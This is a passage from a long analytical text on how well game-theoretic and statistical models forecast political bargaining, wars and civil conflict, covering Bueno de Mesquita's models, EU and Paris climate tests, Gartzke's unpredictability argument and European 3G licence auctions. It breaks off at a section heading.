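Green found no evidence that any of the game theorists in his experiments had built a formal model. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent several decades building such models and has used them to make forecasts for the CIA, the Pentagon and large companies. Experts on a dispute supply numbers describing the parties, and a computer program uses those numbers to predict how the parties will bargain. To judge the models, we have to separate what the experts already knew from what the computer added.

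### How the expected-utility model works

In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) summarises his original model, which he and others call the expected-utility model. The analyst first represents the dispute as a line, such as a range of dates or prices. Experts then estimate three things for each player: its position on the line, its influence (how far it could persuade the others if every player tried as hard as it could) and its salience (how much priority it gives the issue). The analyst does not ask them to forecast the outcome.

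In one of his examples, from 1994, ten European governments had to decide how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. For each position, the table shows the total across the governments that held it of each one's influence multiplied by the salience of the issue to that government.

| Position | Governments | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
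| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | Britain, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The computer goes through every pair of players in turn. In a contest between Britain and Germany, the other governments support whichever position is closer to their own. Governments at seven years are equally far from both and support neither. Britain's chance of winning is therefore 33.6/(33.6 + 24.8), or 0.575.

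Britain now decides whether to challenge Germany. The model treats Germany's salience, 0.8, as the probability that Germany will resist rather than give in. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and nothing changes without a challenge. Britain then expects 0.8 × (0.575 − 0.425) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32 from a challenge. Britain's salience is 0.9, so Germany expects 0.9 × (0.425 − 0.575) + 0.1 × 1, or about −0.04, from challenging Britain.

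Britain expects to gain from a challenge and Germany expects to lose, so the model predicts a compromise that favours Britain. Germany's expected loss is about a ninth of Britain's expected gain, so Germany moves a ninth of the way towards Britain's position, from 4 years to about 4.7. The model would have predicted conflict if both sides had expected to gain, and a stalemate if neither had.

The full model also estimates each player's attitude to risk and lets the two sides disagree about who is stronger. A player under pressure from several rivals moves as little as it can. The computer then repeats the process from the new positions. The forecast is the median position, weighted by influence and salience. In the 1994 example, the forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments negotiated a little longer. The governments agreed on 8.83.

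### An attempt to rebuild it

Bueno de Mesquita did not publish the program, because his former firm owned it, but he maintained that anyone could replicate something close to it from his papers. Three Australian defence researchers, Scholz, Calbert and Smith, found this difficult because the papers contained errors and inconsistent equations. They had to combine formulas from several of the papers, as they describe in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011).

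They compared their version with published graphs showing which side in each pair expected to gain from a challenge. For Belgium and France, every government shown fell in the same category in both. The published graph for the Netherlands matched their results for Luxembourg, and they concluded that the published graph was wrong. They could not reproduce a second example, from 1997, at all.

The reconstruction was also unstable. One setting is the probability that the status quo will continue if a player makes no challenge. Scholz and colleagues matched the 1994 graphs by setting it to 1, but Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 article gives 0.5 as the default. In one comparison, changing it from 1 to 0.5 moved Greece and Belgium into different categories. The forecast never settled either. It was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. Stopping after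 six rounds instead of five would therefore have lowered the forecast by 2.5 years.

Scholz and colleagues thought adopting the model would be premature. Some of the instability may come from their reconstruction rather than the original program, but outsiders cannot tell without the code.

### The newer model

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, needs a fourth number from the experts, which he calls resolve. Higher numbers mean less resolve, with 0 for a player that refuses any compromise and 100 for one that would accept any outcome to get an agreement.

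Each pair of players now plays a longer game. One makes a proposal, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. The first can then offer a compromise or try to coerce the other, which may resist or give in. Neither knows whether its opponent is a hawk, which would rather coerce, even at some loss to itself, than compromise, or a dove, which prefers compromise. Neither knows whether its opponent would retaliate if coerced. Each player gives these possibilities even odds at first and revises the odds by Bayes's rule. With ten players there are 90 such games in every round, because each pair plays twice, once with each side moving first.

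Players mostly ignore proposals that ask too much of them. For example, a player with a resolve score of 30 treats a proposal as credible only if it would move the player by less than 30 per cent of the range of positions, or if the other side can coerce the player into giving in. The player's next position is the average of the credible proposals, weighted by influence and salience.

Game theory supplies only part of this model. Each pair of players reaches an equilibrium while looking only one round ahead. Bueno de Mesquita's own rules determine the utility lost through coercion, how influence, salience and resolve change between rounds, and when bargaining ends. He calls such rules arbitrary but necessary, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds a real negotiation will take. It is therefore hard to tell whether a successful forecast results from the equilibrium or from these rules.

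### What the 90 per cent figure means

In a 2007 profile on the Hoover Institution's website, Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, recalls that the agency tested the original model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known, and that it was accurate 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita attributes a similar figure, for more than 1,700 cases, to Feder's evaluations. He admits that the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

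Green pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time, so the model seemed to add nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of Feder's result. Feder had distinguished between forecasting roughly the right outcome (hitting the target) and getting it exactly right (hitting the bull's-eye). The model and the analysts both hit the target about 90 per cent of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

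This is a good answer to Green, since a government preparing for a negotiation needs to know the likely terms as well as the general direction. But it does not show that the model's reasoning was better than the analysts', because Feder also said that their reports were vague even when they were right. The model always predicts a specific point on a line, so it has a chance of hitting the bull's-eye every time, which a vague report can hardly do however much its author knows. The comparison would have been fairer if the analysts had also had to name a point.

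The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of expert forecasts, raised two further objections in 2009. One was that a hit rate means little unless the questions are hard, since a weather forecaster in Phoenix can be right on most days by never predicting rain. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) answered with a list of questions from the CIA's applications of the model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexation, and whether a coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These do not look easy, but the dates of the forecasts are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious the answers seemed at the time.

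The Iranian forecast is easier to check because he published it in 1984. It named Khamenei and Rafsanjani as the likely leaders although, according to the Hoover profile, Khomeini had already chosen someone else. Both men took power in 1989. This was a remarkable success, but one forecast isn't enough to show how often the model is right.

Tetlock also objected that the model might do no more than averaging. The CIA evaluation, at least as Feder and Bueno de Mesquita describe it, did not test this.

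### The European Union contest

Researchers did test it on European Union legislation. *The European Union Decides* (2006), which Robert Thomson edited with three colleagues, compared many bargaining and voting models on the same 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals. For each issue, experts placed each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how important the issue was to them. The researchers gave the players equal influence where the rules required unanimity, and otherwise used an index of voting power. A model's error was the distance between its forecast and the actual decision.

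One of the simplest competitors was the weighted average. If player *i* has position *xᵢ*, influence *cᵢ* and salience *sᵢ*, the forecast is

Σ*cᵢsᵢxᵢ* / Σ*cᵢsᵢ*

The following example has three players.

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The forecast is (0.8 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.4 × 100)/2 = 48. A has twice as much influence as B but cares half as much, so both have a weight of 0.8.

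The political scientist Christopher Achen compared the models' forecasts in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, a chapter of the book. According to Bueno de Mesquita's summary, the weighted average did about as well as any of the more complex models, or better. The book's concluding chapter, *Evidence with insight* by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, calls it the best predictor. Bueno de Mesquita's original model did much worse than the weighted average and only slightly better than models of the formal voting rules. It had done as well as its rivals in a smaller European test in 1994, a result that *Evidence with insight* attributes to statistical luck.

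Achen showed that if players' losses grow with the square of their distance from the outcome, the weighted average is approximately the Nash bargaining solution. That solution is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to a breakdown. Suppose a breakdown would cost every player the same large amount *D*, while player *i*'s loss from outcome *x* is *sᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)². With each player weighted by influence *cᵢ*, the solution maximises Σ*cᵢ* ln(*D* − *sᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)²). When *D* is large, this is nearly the same as minimising Σ*cᵢsᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)², which the weighted average does exactly. The Nash solution assumes that players can make binding agreements, and it leaves out the challenges and threats that Bueno de Mesquita's models are about.

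Schneider and colleagues think threats are rare in everyday European lawmaking. Governments try to reach unanimity even when a majority could outvote the rest, because each expects to need the others on some later issue. Dutch diplomats said that in December 2004 President Chirac overcame Cyprus's opposition to a deal on talks with Turkey by telling the Cypriot president, "This is not the way we do business in the EU." In sociological terms, this was an appeal to group norms.

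The contest may exaggerate how well compromise predicts outcomes, because it included only proposals that ended in a decision. Compromise probably failed on the others, which the Commission had withdrawn or governments were still arguing about. The contest also included no dispute that could have ended in fighting, so its results are of little use for forecasting war.

The measurements were also rough. Three-quarters of the outcomes were multiples of ten, which suggests the experts used a fairly crude scale. Slapin argues in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that once researchers allow for measurement error, the data cannot distinguish between most of the models. Small differences in prediction error therefore mean little, but the gap between the average and Bueno de Mesquita's original model is larger, at nearly eight points.

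### The newer model on the same data

In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita tested the newer model on the original 162 issues and on nine additional European issues for which Thomson had estimates of resolve. No such estimates existed for the 162, so he gave every player a resolve score of 50. He also chose two subsets in which he expected harder bargaining: 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, and 111 that involved new legislation instead of amendments. The table gives the median error followed by the mean error, with equal influence for all players.

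| Issues | Newer model | Weighted average | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on resolve | 7.7 / 8.9 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 21.5 |
| 37 with no policy to fall back on | 8.2 / 16.9 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 10.0 / 29.4 |
| 111 on new legislation | 12.9 / 23.4 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 31.1 |
| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.5 / 30.2 |

The newer model clearly improves on the original, but the evidence that it beats the weighted average is much weaker. On the nine issues, its mean error was 2.9 points smaller than the weighted average's, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. On the full set, the weighted average had a slightly smaller mean error but a slightly larger median error.

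The newer model's results also depend on how the researcher measures influence. Bueno de Mesquita preferred equal influence because he thinks European governments treat each other roughly as equals, and this measure generally gave more accurate forecasts. With the contest's original measure, the newer model's median error on all 162 issues rises to 16.2, and the weighted average's falls to 14.0. The weighted average is also more accurate on the 111 issues.

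He found some support for his view that the model suits harder bargaining. In regressions designed to select the best predictors of the outcome, the newer model did best on the nine issues and on both subsets, while the weighted average did best only on the full set. His theory implies this pattern, but he chose the subsets after the original contest, when he already knew the outcomes.

When he also gave every player a resolve score of 50 on the nine issues, the newer model's median error rose from 7.7 to 16.0 and its mean error from 8.9 to 22.2. Without information about resolve, the model did much worse than the weighted average, which does not use that information.

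The average might also have improved if it had used the same information. In the three-player example, suppose A is flexible, with a resolve score of 80, B scores 50 and C is stubborn, with a score of 20. Multiplying each weight by the player's stubbornness gives A 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, B 0.4 and C 0.32, which moves the forecast from 48 to about 63. Bueno de Mesquita did not test such an average, so we can't tell whether the newer model did well on the nine issues because of its game theory or because the experts knew who would not budge.

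### The Paris climate talks and a forecast of democracy

Forecasts of the 2015 Paris climate talks provide a better test, because the researchers published them before the final round. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) compared the Predictioneer's Game with a survey of 38 climate experts and with a model in which countries trade concessions across issues. This time the researchers had estimates of flexibility, and they placed the possible outcomes of 13 issues on scales from 0 to 100. They later adjusted some inputs to make the comparison fairer, which changed the forecasts slightly.

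| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' forecasts | 14.9 |
| Trading within groups of related issues | 18.6 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 |
| Trading across all issues | 24.4 |

The experts' average was closer than the Predictioneer's Game on nine of the 13 issues, but only the average's advantage over individual experts was statistically significant. Sprinz and colleagues did not report the simpler benchmark of forecasting 50 on every issue. By their coding of the agreement, it would have had a mean error of 18.8, slightly better than the Predictioneer's Game. That coding is uncertain, because the independent experts they consulted disagreed by more than 20 points on eight of the issues. Even so, these results give no reason to prefer the model to a survey of experts.

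The results also don't show how the countries reached agreement. In the Predictioneer's Game, players may coerce each other and settle each issue separately, while in the trading model they exchange favours. But the two models' forecasts were about equally accurate when trades stayed within related issues.

Bueno de Mesquita reports a more favourable result in *Judging Judgment*. Using only data from 1980, the newer model estimated how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. A forecast of no change was more accurate in the 1980s, with a mean error of 8 per cent compared with the model's 16. From 2001 to 2008, the model's error was 19 per cent, compared with 29 for the no-change forecast.

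He developed the newer model long after the Cold War, so these were not advance forecasts, though he used no later data on the countries. Predicting no change is also a rather weak baseline for a period in which many dictatorships fell. He measured influence by national income, and most of the richest countries were democracies, so a simple rule that moved every country towards the weighted average might also have predicted a shift to democracy. A comparison with that rule would show more clearly what the bargaining adds.

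### What the strategic calculations add

The European data roughly separate the effect of the strategic reasoning from that of the inputs. The original model and the weighted average start from the same positions, influence and salience, so any difference in their errors comes from the model's challenges and concessions. Across all 162 issues, these raised the mean error from 22.5 for the average to 30.2 for the model. The newer model's calculations made almost no difference on the full set but reduced the mean error by 2.5 points on the 37 issues with no policy to fall back on.

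Most of the models' success on this kind of question therefore seems to come from the inputs. The method still contributes to that success, because it requires experts to describe every player separately before anyone forecasts the outcome, and the choice of which three numbers to collect came from theory. The strategic calculations may help when players bargain hard and nobody can fall back on an old policy, but there is little evidence for this.

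Such a model can also be used to explain outcomes and plan negotiations. Schneider and colleagues note that an average may predict well without explaining why a decision ended up in the middle. It also gives a negotiator little idea of whom to approach first, or when a threat would backfire. Feder valued Bueno de Mesquita's models partly because analysts could change an input and see how the forecast changed. That is useful only if the model responds as real players would, and accurate forecasts of final outcomes do not show that it does.

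Evidence on the quality of the advice is scarcer. In the Hoover profile, Bueno de Mesquita says that in lawsuits his firm obtained settlements 40 per cent better, on average, than the client's lawyers thought possible. The advice may be very valuable if the figure is right, but the benchmark is the lawyers' own estimate, and lawyers who don't want to disappoint a client have reason to keep it low.

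## Whether wars can be predicted at all

The models in the European Union contest had to predict where negotiators would settle. Predicting whether talks will fail and lead to war may be much harder. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that such prediction is largely impossible. He accepts Fearon's game-theoretic bargaining model, in which private information can lead rational states to war. If the model is right, he says, researchers may learn to predict crises, but their guesses about which crises become wars will be little better than chance.

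### From uncertainty to unpredictability

Suppose A and B are in a crisis, and both can see a fact that makes B more willing to fight. A can demand less in response, and the fact then changes the terms of the deal but does not cause a war.

Now suppose that A cannot see the fact. The fact can still cause a war, because A may demand more than B will accept, but it can't have influenced A's choice of demand. A will sometimes overestimate what B will concede and sometimes underestimate it. A rational government that usually erred in the same direction would change its demands to correct for this. A's beliefs must therefore be right on average, and its error in any one crisis must be random. Gartzke compares A to an archer who corrects for known conditions but still can't land every arrow in the same spot.

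The same uncertainty exists in crises that end peacefully. A weak state can bluff successfully only if it looks like a strong one, so outsiders can't tell the two apart unless they know more than the opponent does. Gartzke points to a similar argument in finance, that share prices already reflect what traders know, so only surprises move them.

Researchers can still predict peace between most pairs of states, because most have no quarrel or no means of fighting each other. Gartzke thinks case studies reveal little about why wars start if the same conditions can lead to either war or peace. A case in which those conditions led to war proves little, and a case in which they didn't can't refute the theory that they make war possible. He therefore prefers large samples that include crises without wars.

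### An error in the coin-toss prediction

Gartzke supports his claim with a version of Fearon's $100 game. Each side has an even chance of winning all the money by fighting. Fighting costs A $20, and it costs B an amount that A doesn't know. Suppose this amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. According to Gartzke, A's best demand is the most that B would accept if its cost were average, which is $75 here. B's cost is below average half the time, so half of these crises end in war.

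But A can do better than that. War is worth $30 to A, so a demand of $75 gives it an expected 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 75 = $52.50. If A demands $65, only a B with a cost below $15 fights. The risk of war falls to 30 per cent, and A expects 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 65 = $54.50. More generally, if A's cost is *a* and B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*, A's best demand leads to war with probability

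1/2 − *a*/(2*C*)

This holds as long as *a* is less than *C*. If *a* is greater, A makes a demand that B is certain to accept. The risk is one-half only if war costs A nothing.

The correction matters because outsiders may be able to estimate *a* and *C*. A crisis should be less dangerous when war would do A more harm. A knows this too, but it has no reason to offset the difference, because it is already running the risk that suits it best. A's chance of winning is also visible, but it doesn't appear in the formula, because a stronger A demands more in bargaining, which cancels out the effect on the risk of war.

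A weaker version of Gartzke's argument still holds. If two crises have the same *a* and *C*, whether each ends in war depends on B's actual cost, which only B knows. An outsider can correctly put the chance of war at 30 per cent without being able to tell which three crises in ten will end in war. Gartzke accepts that wars should be more common between states that are more uncertain about each other, and less common between states with good ways of signalling.

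### Whether commitment problems are an exception

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, does not depend on uncertainty. Gartzke largely dismisses it by asking how a war caused by a commitment problem could end. If the final settlement solves the problem, he argues, two sides that foresee it could agree to it without fighting, and if they can't foresee it, uncertainty is the real cause. If no settlement solves the problem, they must fight until one of them is physically unable to continue, and the prospect of such a war should deter both. Wars of this kind must therefore be intense and relatively rare.

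This leaves out what the fighting changes. In the earlier example of a rising state, both sides could foresee what a war would settle and would have preferred a peaceful division, but without a war A would have grown stronger and demanded more. War can solve a commitment problem by destroying an army or moving a border, which signing the eventual peace terms in advance would not do. The war also doesn't have to continue until one side is completely defeated. In the example, each side lost only 0.1 from the fighting.

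Gartzke makes a better point when he suggests that the rising state could give something in advance that it can't easily take back, such as foreign aid or technical help. In the example, A could offer B the whole territory in the first period plus a gift worth slightly more than 0.1, and both would be better off than in a war. This works only if A has such a gift to offer.

Wars caused by commitment problems should also be easier to predict, because an outsider who can see the shift in power coming has most of the information needed. In Quek's experiment, an observer who knew only whether the stronger side could change its demand later could have predicted about 70 per cent of the games correctly. Always predicting peace would have been correct about 60 per cent of the time. Shifts that clear are probably rare outside a laboratory.

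### Which crises turn violent

Historical crises provide a more direct test of the coin-toss claim. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) summarises data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which counts a case as a crisis if leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes and 17 per cent full-scale war. Gartzke expected states that meet his conditions to fight about as often as not. His estimate is far too high for full-scale war alone, but fairly close if serious clashes are included.

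The rates also vary with facts that outsiders can often see.

| Type of crisis | Share reaching serious clashes or war |
|---|---|
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% |
| Leaders saw a less grave threat | 37% |

If the three kinds of opening cover nearly all the crises, a forecaster who predicted serious fighting only after a violent opening would be right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for one who never predicted it. Part of this improvement means little, because a crisis that opens with violence already involves some fighting.

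The corrected formula predicts more wars when a government thinks its survival is at risk, because *a* is relative to the stakes, so *a* is low. A conflict theorist would also expect more fighting, because Coser held that danger to the whole group unites it. The difference between 37 and 69 per cent in the figures on threats is therefore evidence against the coin toss, but it doesn't favour either framework.

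### What the balance of power predicts

Most statistical models of war start with every pair of countries in the world instead of with crises. As Rao points out, that includes pairs such as Indonesia and Bolivia, which have nothing to fight about. Almost any cause looks unimportant in such data. A cause that doubles the odds of war raises a chance of 1 in 10,000 to only about 2 in 10,000, but it raises a chance of one-third to one-half. *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng, 2004) likewise concludes that the causes of conflict have tiny effects in the vast majority of cases.

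Researchers have often used these data to test whether equal or unequal power leads to war. The usual measure of power combines a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. *The Balance of Power and War*, a worked example for students, applies it to pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. The stronger country in a pair was more likely to start a confrontation, but very unequal pairs had fewer confrontations overall. These results can both be true if inequality makes weak countries much more cautious and strong ones only slightly bolder, although the example presents them as contradictory.

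Either way, the effect of relative power is small. By the example's estimates, the odds that a country starts a confrontation are about a fifth higher when it is ten times as powerful as its rival than when the two are equally matched. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. The small effect of power counts against theories that explain war mainly by the balance of power, but the bargaining model predicts it, because known strength should affect the terms of a deal more than the chance of war.

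A less flattering explanation is that the measure is bad. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard power ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes ended. They used machine learning to combine the components of the same data into a new score that estimates each side's chance of winning, which is roughly the *p* of the bargaining model. The score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio, though that may still be modest, since the ratio predicted almost nothing. But it means that many earlier studies had hardly measured the balance of power. When Carroll and Kenkel replaced the ratio with their score in 18 of those studies, the fit usually improved, including on data not used to estimate the models.

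They also returned to Powell's idea that war is most likely when the distribution of power differs from the distribution of benefits. An earlier study using the standard ratio had reached a different conclusion, but with the new score, the probability of conflict was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits was much stronger. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, report a similar pattern within countries. They estimated the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East from group characteristics and the outcomes of civil wars, and found that the gap between a group's military and political power was crucial to how likely it was to enter a conflict.

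The finding that strong but excluded groups are more likely to rebel is some of the best statistical support for the bargaining approach. It also counts against Gartzke's strong claim, because it identifies a condition that makes fighting more likely. But it supports the model more as an explanation than as a forecasting tool, since a government can know that such a group is dangerous without knowing in which year the group will rebel.

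### Arms races as a warning

Conflict theory can be tested the same way. If escalation leads to war, signs of escalation should help predict it. *simple tests for arms races war* (2025) reproduces figures from two earlier studies of arms races, the form of escalation Richardson modelled. Paul Diehl found wars in 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer in Susan Sample's larger set of disputes involving major states, with wars in 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race (26 per cent) and 17 of 204 without (8 per cent).

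In Sample's data, an arms race triples the risk of war but is still a poor predictor of it. A forecaster who predicted war whenever there was an arms race would have raised 39 false alarms and missed 17 of the 31 wars. The forecasts would have been right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for someone who always predicted peace.

### A forecast built on escalation

The most ambitious test of escalation theory concerns civil war. Older models relied mainly on a country's structure, such as its income, type of government and terrain. Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance* (2014) explains that these models are good at identifying countries at risk, such as Mauritania, but bad at predicting when a war will begin. Features such as terrain stay the same from year to year, so they can't help predict the timing.

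Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, tried to predict the timing of civil wars from what governments and their opponents were doing to each other. They used a database that sorts reported events into more than 300 types, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. Other forecasters had usually combined these types into broad totals of conflict and cooperation, but Blair and Sambanis chose a small set of variables based on theories of how conflicts escalate. They then compared their model with more mechanical alternatives.

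Blair and Sambanis measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve compares the share of wars that a model correctly predicts with the share of peaceful cases in which it wrongly predicts war, at every possible threshold for predicting war. The area is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which a war began than to a randomly chosen case in which none did. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The basic escalation model scored 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months. Some other versions reached 0.92. They concluded that the theory had improved the forecasts.

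Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, disputed Blair and Sambanis's finding that the escalation model did better than the mechanical models. They found errors in two of the structural models in the comparison. Blair and Sambanis had also published a list of the thirty countries most at risk in early 2016, but had scored it by whether a country was having a civil war, not whether one had begun. The main dispute was over smoothing. An ROC curve rises in large steps when there are few wars, and Blair and Sambanis had fitted a smooth curve before measuring the area under it. When Beger and colleagues corrected the errors and used the original steps, several of the mechanical models did better than the escalation model.

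Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that this conclusion was false and depended entirely on the choice not to smooth. They reported that their model did as well as or better than its rivals on a range of other measures.

The data probably include too few wars to settle the argument. Only 11 civil wars began in the test period, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Each war contributes one-eleventh of an unsmoothed AUC, so moving one from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.09. Keeping the smoothed curves, they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the score of 0.85, and the escalation model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives they checked. The model performs respectably for a small one built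 on theory, but there is no good evidence that the theory made it more accurate.

In *Racing Horses* (2011), Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt warned that political scientists often declared the wrong forecasting model the winner because they ignored uncertainty. Years later, nine of the 12 civil-war forecasting papers that Kapoor and Narayanan could check in full still did not test whether one model was really better than another.

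More powerful methods have not made up for the shortage of wars. Four of the 12 papers claimed that complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. All four tests used information that a real forecaster would not have had. One included variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' largest remaining advantage was 0.01 in AUC.

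### Continuing wars and new ones

A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms, because new wars are so rare. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) gives an example in which a model correctly predicted 15 onsets but also predicted 245 that never happened, so about 6 per cent of its alarms were right. A foreign ministry could use such predictions to decide which countries to watch, but they are too unreliable for deciding where to send troops.

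For this reason some researchers now report the area under the precision-recall curve, which compares the share of alarms that are correct with the share of conflicts the model predicts. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) used this measure in tests on data from ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, and from a similar system called Conflict Forecast. Open-source models performed as well as the closed systems and sometimes slightly better. This suggests that forecasters can reach the current level of accuracy without a secret method, and that a better algorithm alone may not improve it much.

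Much of what these systems can predict is the continuation of existing violence. Vision of Humanity's *Predicting civil conflict* reports that existing civil conflict was its model's best predictor of future conflict. *Catching the trigger*, a study of disputes between states from 1995 to 2014, includes 4,868 months in which a pair of states was in conflict, only 830 of which were the start of a conflict. A forecaster who assumed that every dispute would continue for another month could predict about 83 per cent of the conflict months without foreseeing any new dispute.

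*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) used two decades of detailed local records and hundreds of risk factors to forecast violence one year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia. The models reliably found places where violence was high and persistent, but they were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. The researchers judged that even this unusually rich data was not enough for a workable early-warning system.

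Violence tends to persist in the same places. This could be because one attack leads to another, through the feedback loops that conflict theory describes, or because some places are always more prone to violence than others. Suppose half of all countries have a 20 per cent chance of violence every year and the other half a 1 per cent chance, and that violence never causes more violence. A country with violence this year then has a 19 per cent chance of it next year, compared with about 9 per cent for a country without. To find evidence of a feedback loop, researchers have to compare the same place before and after an attack, or compare places where an attack succeeded with similar places where one failed.

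A theory of escalation should be most useful for predicting which small conflicts will grow, and that is where the forecasts for Colombia and Indonesia were weakest. Conflict theorists therefore can't yet cite forecasts as evidence that they have identified the right feedback loops. The weak forecasts don't refute Collins either, because the models included no measures of solidarity or of how quickly stories of atrocities spread.

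The difficulty of predicting new wars only weakly supports Gartzke's argument, because missing data would also make them hard to predict. If better public information keeps improving forecasts, missing data was the main problem. Gartzke's explanation looks better if forecasts stop improving even though leaders' private records would have revealed that war was coming.

Forecasts could also help decide between the two frameworks. Fearon observed, in a passage Gartzke quotes, that academics can out-predict leaders only if the leaders have significant biases. Collins thinks they do, because a polarised group overrates itself and expects to win. Online forecasting sites now publish dated probabilities, and users of one, Metaculus, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50 per cent two weeks before it happened. Historians could eventually compare such figures with governments' private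 expectations across many crises. If outsiders were repeatedly better than leaders at judging how hard an opponent would fight, the leaders' mistakes would not be random, and the rationalist account would be missing an important cause of war.

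## Auctions and patrols, where the rules of the game are known

Game theorists have had more practical success with contests whose rules are set beforehand. Governments have hired them to design auctions, and police forces and coast guards have used their software to schedule patrols. The opponents still try to outwit each other, as states do in a crisis, but the analyst knows what each can do and has a fairly good idea of what each wants.

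### Selling radio licences

In 2000 and 2001, nine European countries auctioned the radio-frequency licences that companies needed to offer third-generation mobile-phone services. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares the revenues, which ranged from 650 euros per person in Britain to 20 in Switzerland for similar licences.

Most of these countries used a simultaneous ascending auction. The government offers several licences at once, and the price of each rises separately as firms bid for it. Bidding stays open on all the licences until no firm wants to bid again on any of them, so a firm outbid on one can switch to another.

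This format can deter weaker firms. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to an established operator and 80 to a newcomer, and preparing a bid costs 2. The operator can top any bid the newcomer can afford. The newcomer would spend 2 and lose, so it stays away, and the operator pays only the reserve price, the minimum the government will accept, instead of 80. In a sealed-bid auction, where each firm makes a single secret bid, the operator may bid low, hoping for a bargain. A newcomer planning to bid 60 would gain 20 by winning, so it should enter if its chance of winning is better than one in ten.

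Britain first planned to sell four licences, but it already had four mobile operators. Klemperer, the government's main adviser on auction theory, feared that newcomers would not bother to bid. The advisers therefore designed a hybrid, in which the price would rise until five bidders remained and those five would then make sealed bids. It worked very well in laboratory experiments, but then a fifth licence became available. No firm could win more than one, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, and the government could use an ordinary ascending auction instead. Nine newcomers bid against the four operators. The auction ended on 27 April 2000 and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5 per cent of Britain's gross national product, according to Binmore and Klemperer's *The Biggest Auction Ever*.

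Switzerland copied the British format later that year to sell four licences. At least one company hired bidding consultants, then dropped out when it learned how little chance the rules gave it against stronger rivals. The government also let firms agree at the last minute to bid jointly, and in the week before the auction the field shrank from nine bidders to four. With four bidders for four licences, hardly any of them had a reason to raise the price. The government postponed the sale and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders successfully argued that the law bound the government to the original ones. They paid 2.5 per cent more than a very low reserve price.

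The Swiss designers had overlooked the basic questions of who would turn up and whether the bidders would compete. Investors had also become less enthusiastic about telephone companies since the British sale, but this explains only a small part of the difference, since analysts still expected 400 to 600 euros per head a week before the scheduled start. Klemperer also cites a study of share prices by Roland Meeks. When the field fell from five bidders to four, the share price of Swisscom, one of the winners, jumped by an amount that implied a fall of about 570 euros per head in the expected cost of the licences. The margin of error was 320 euros either way, but even the low end is many times what the Swiss government received.

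### What the theory predicted about the bidders

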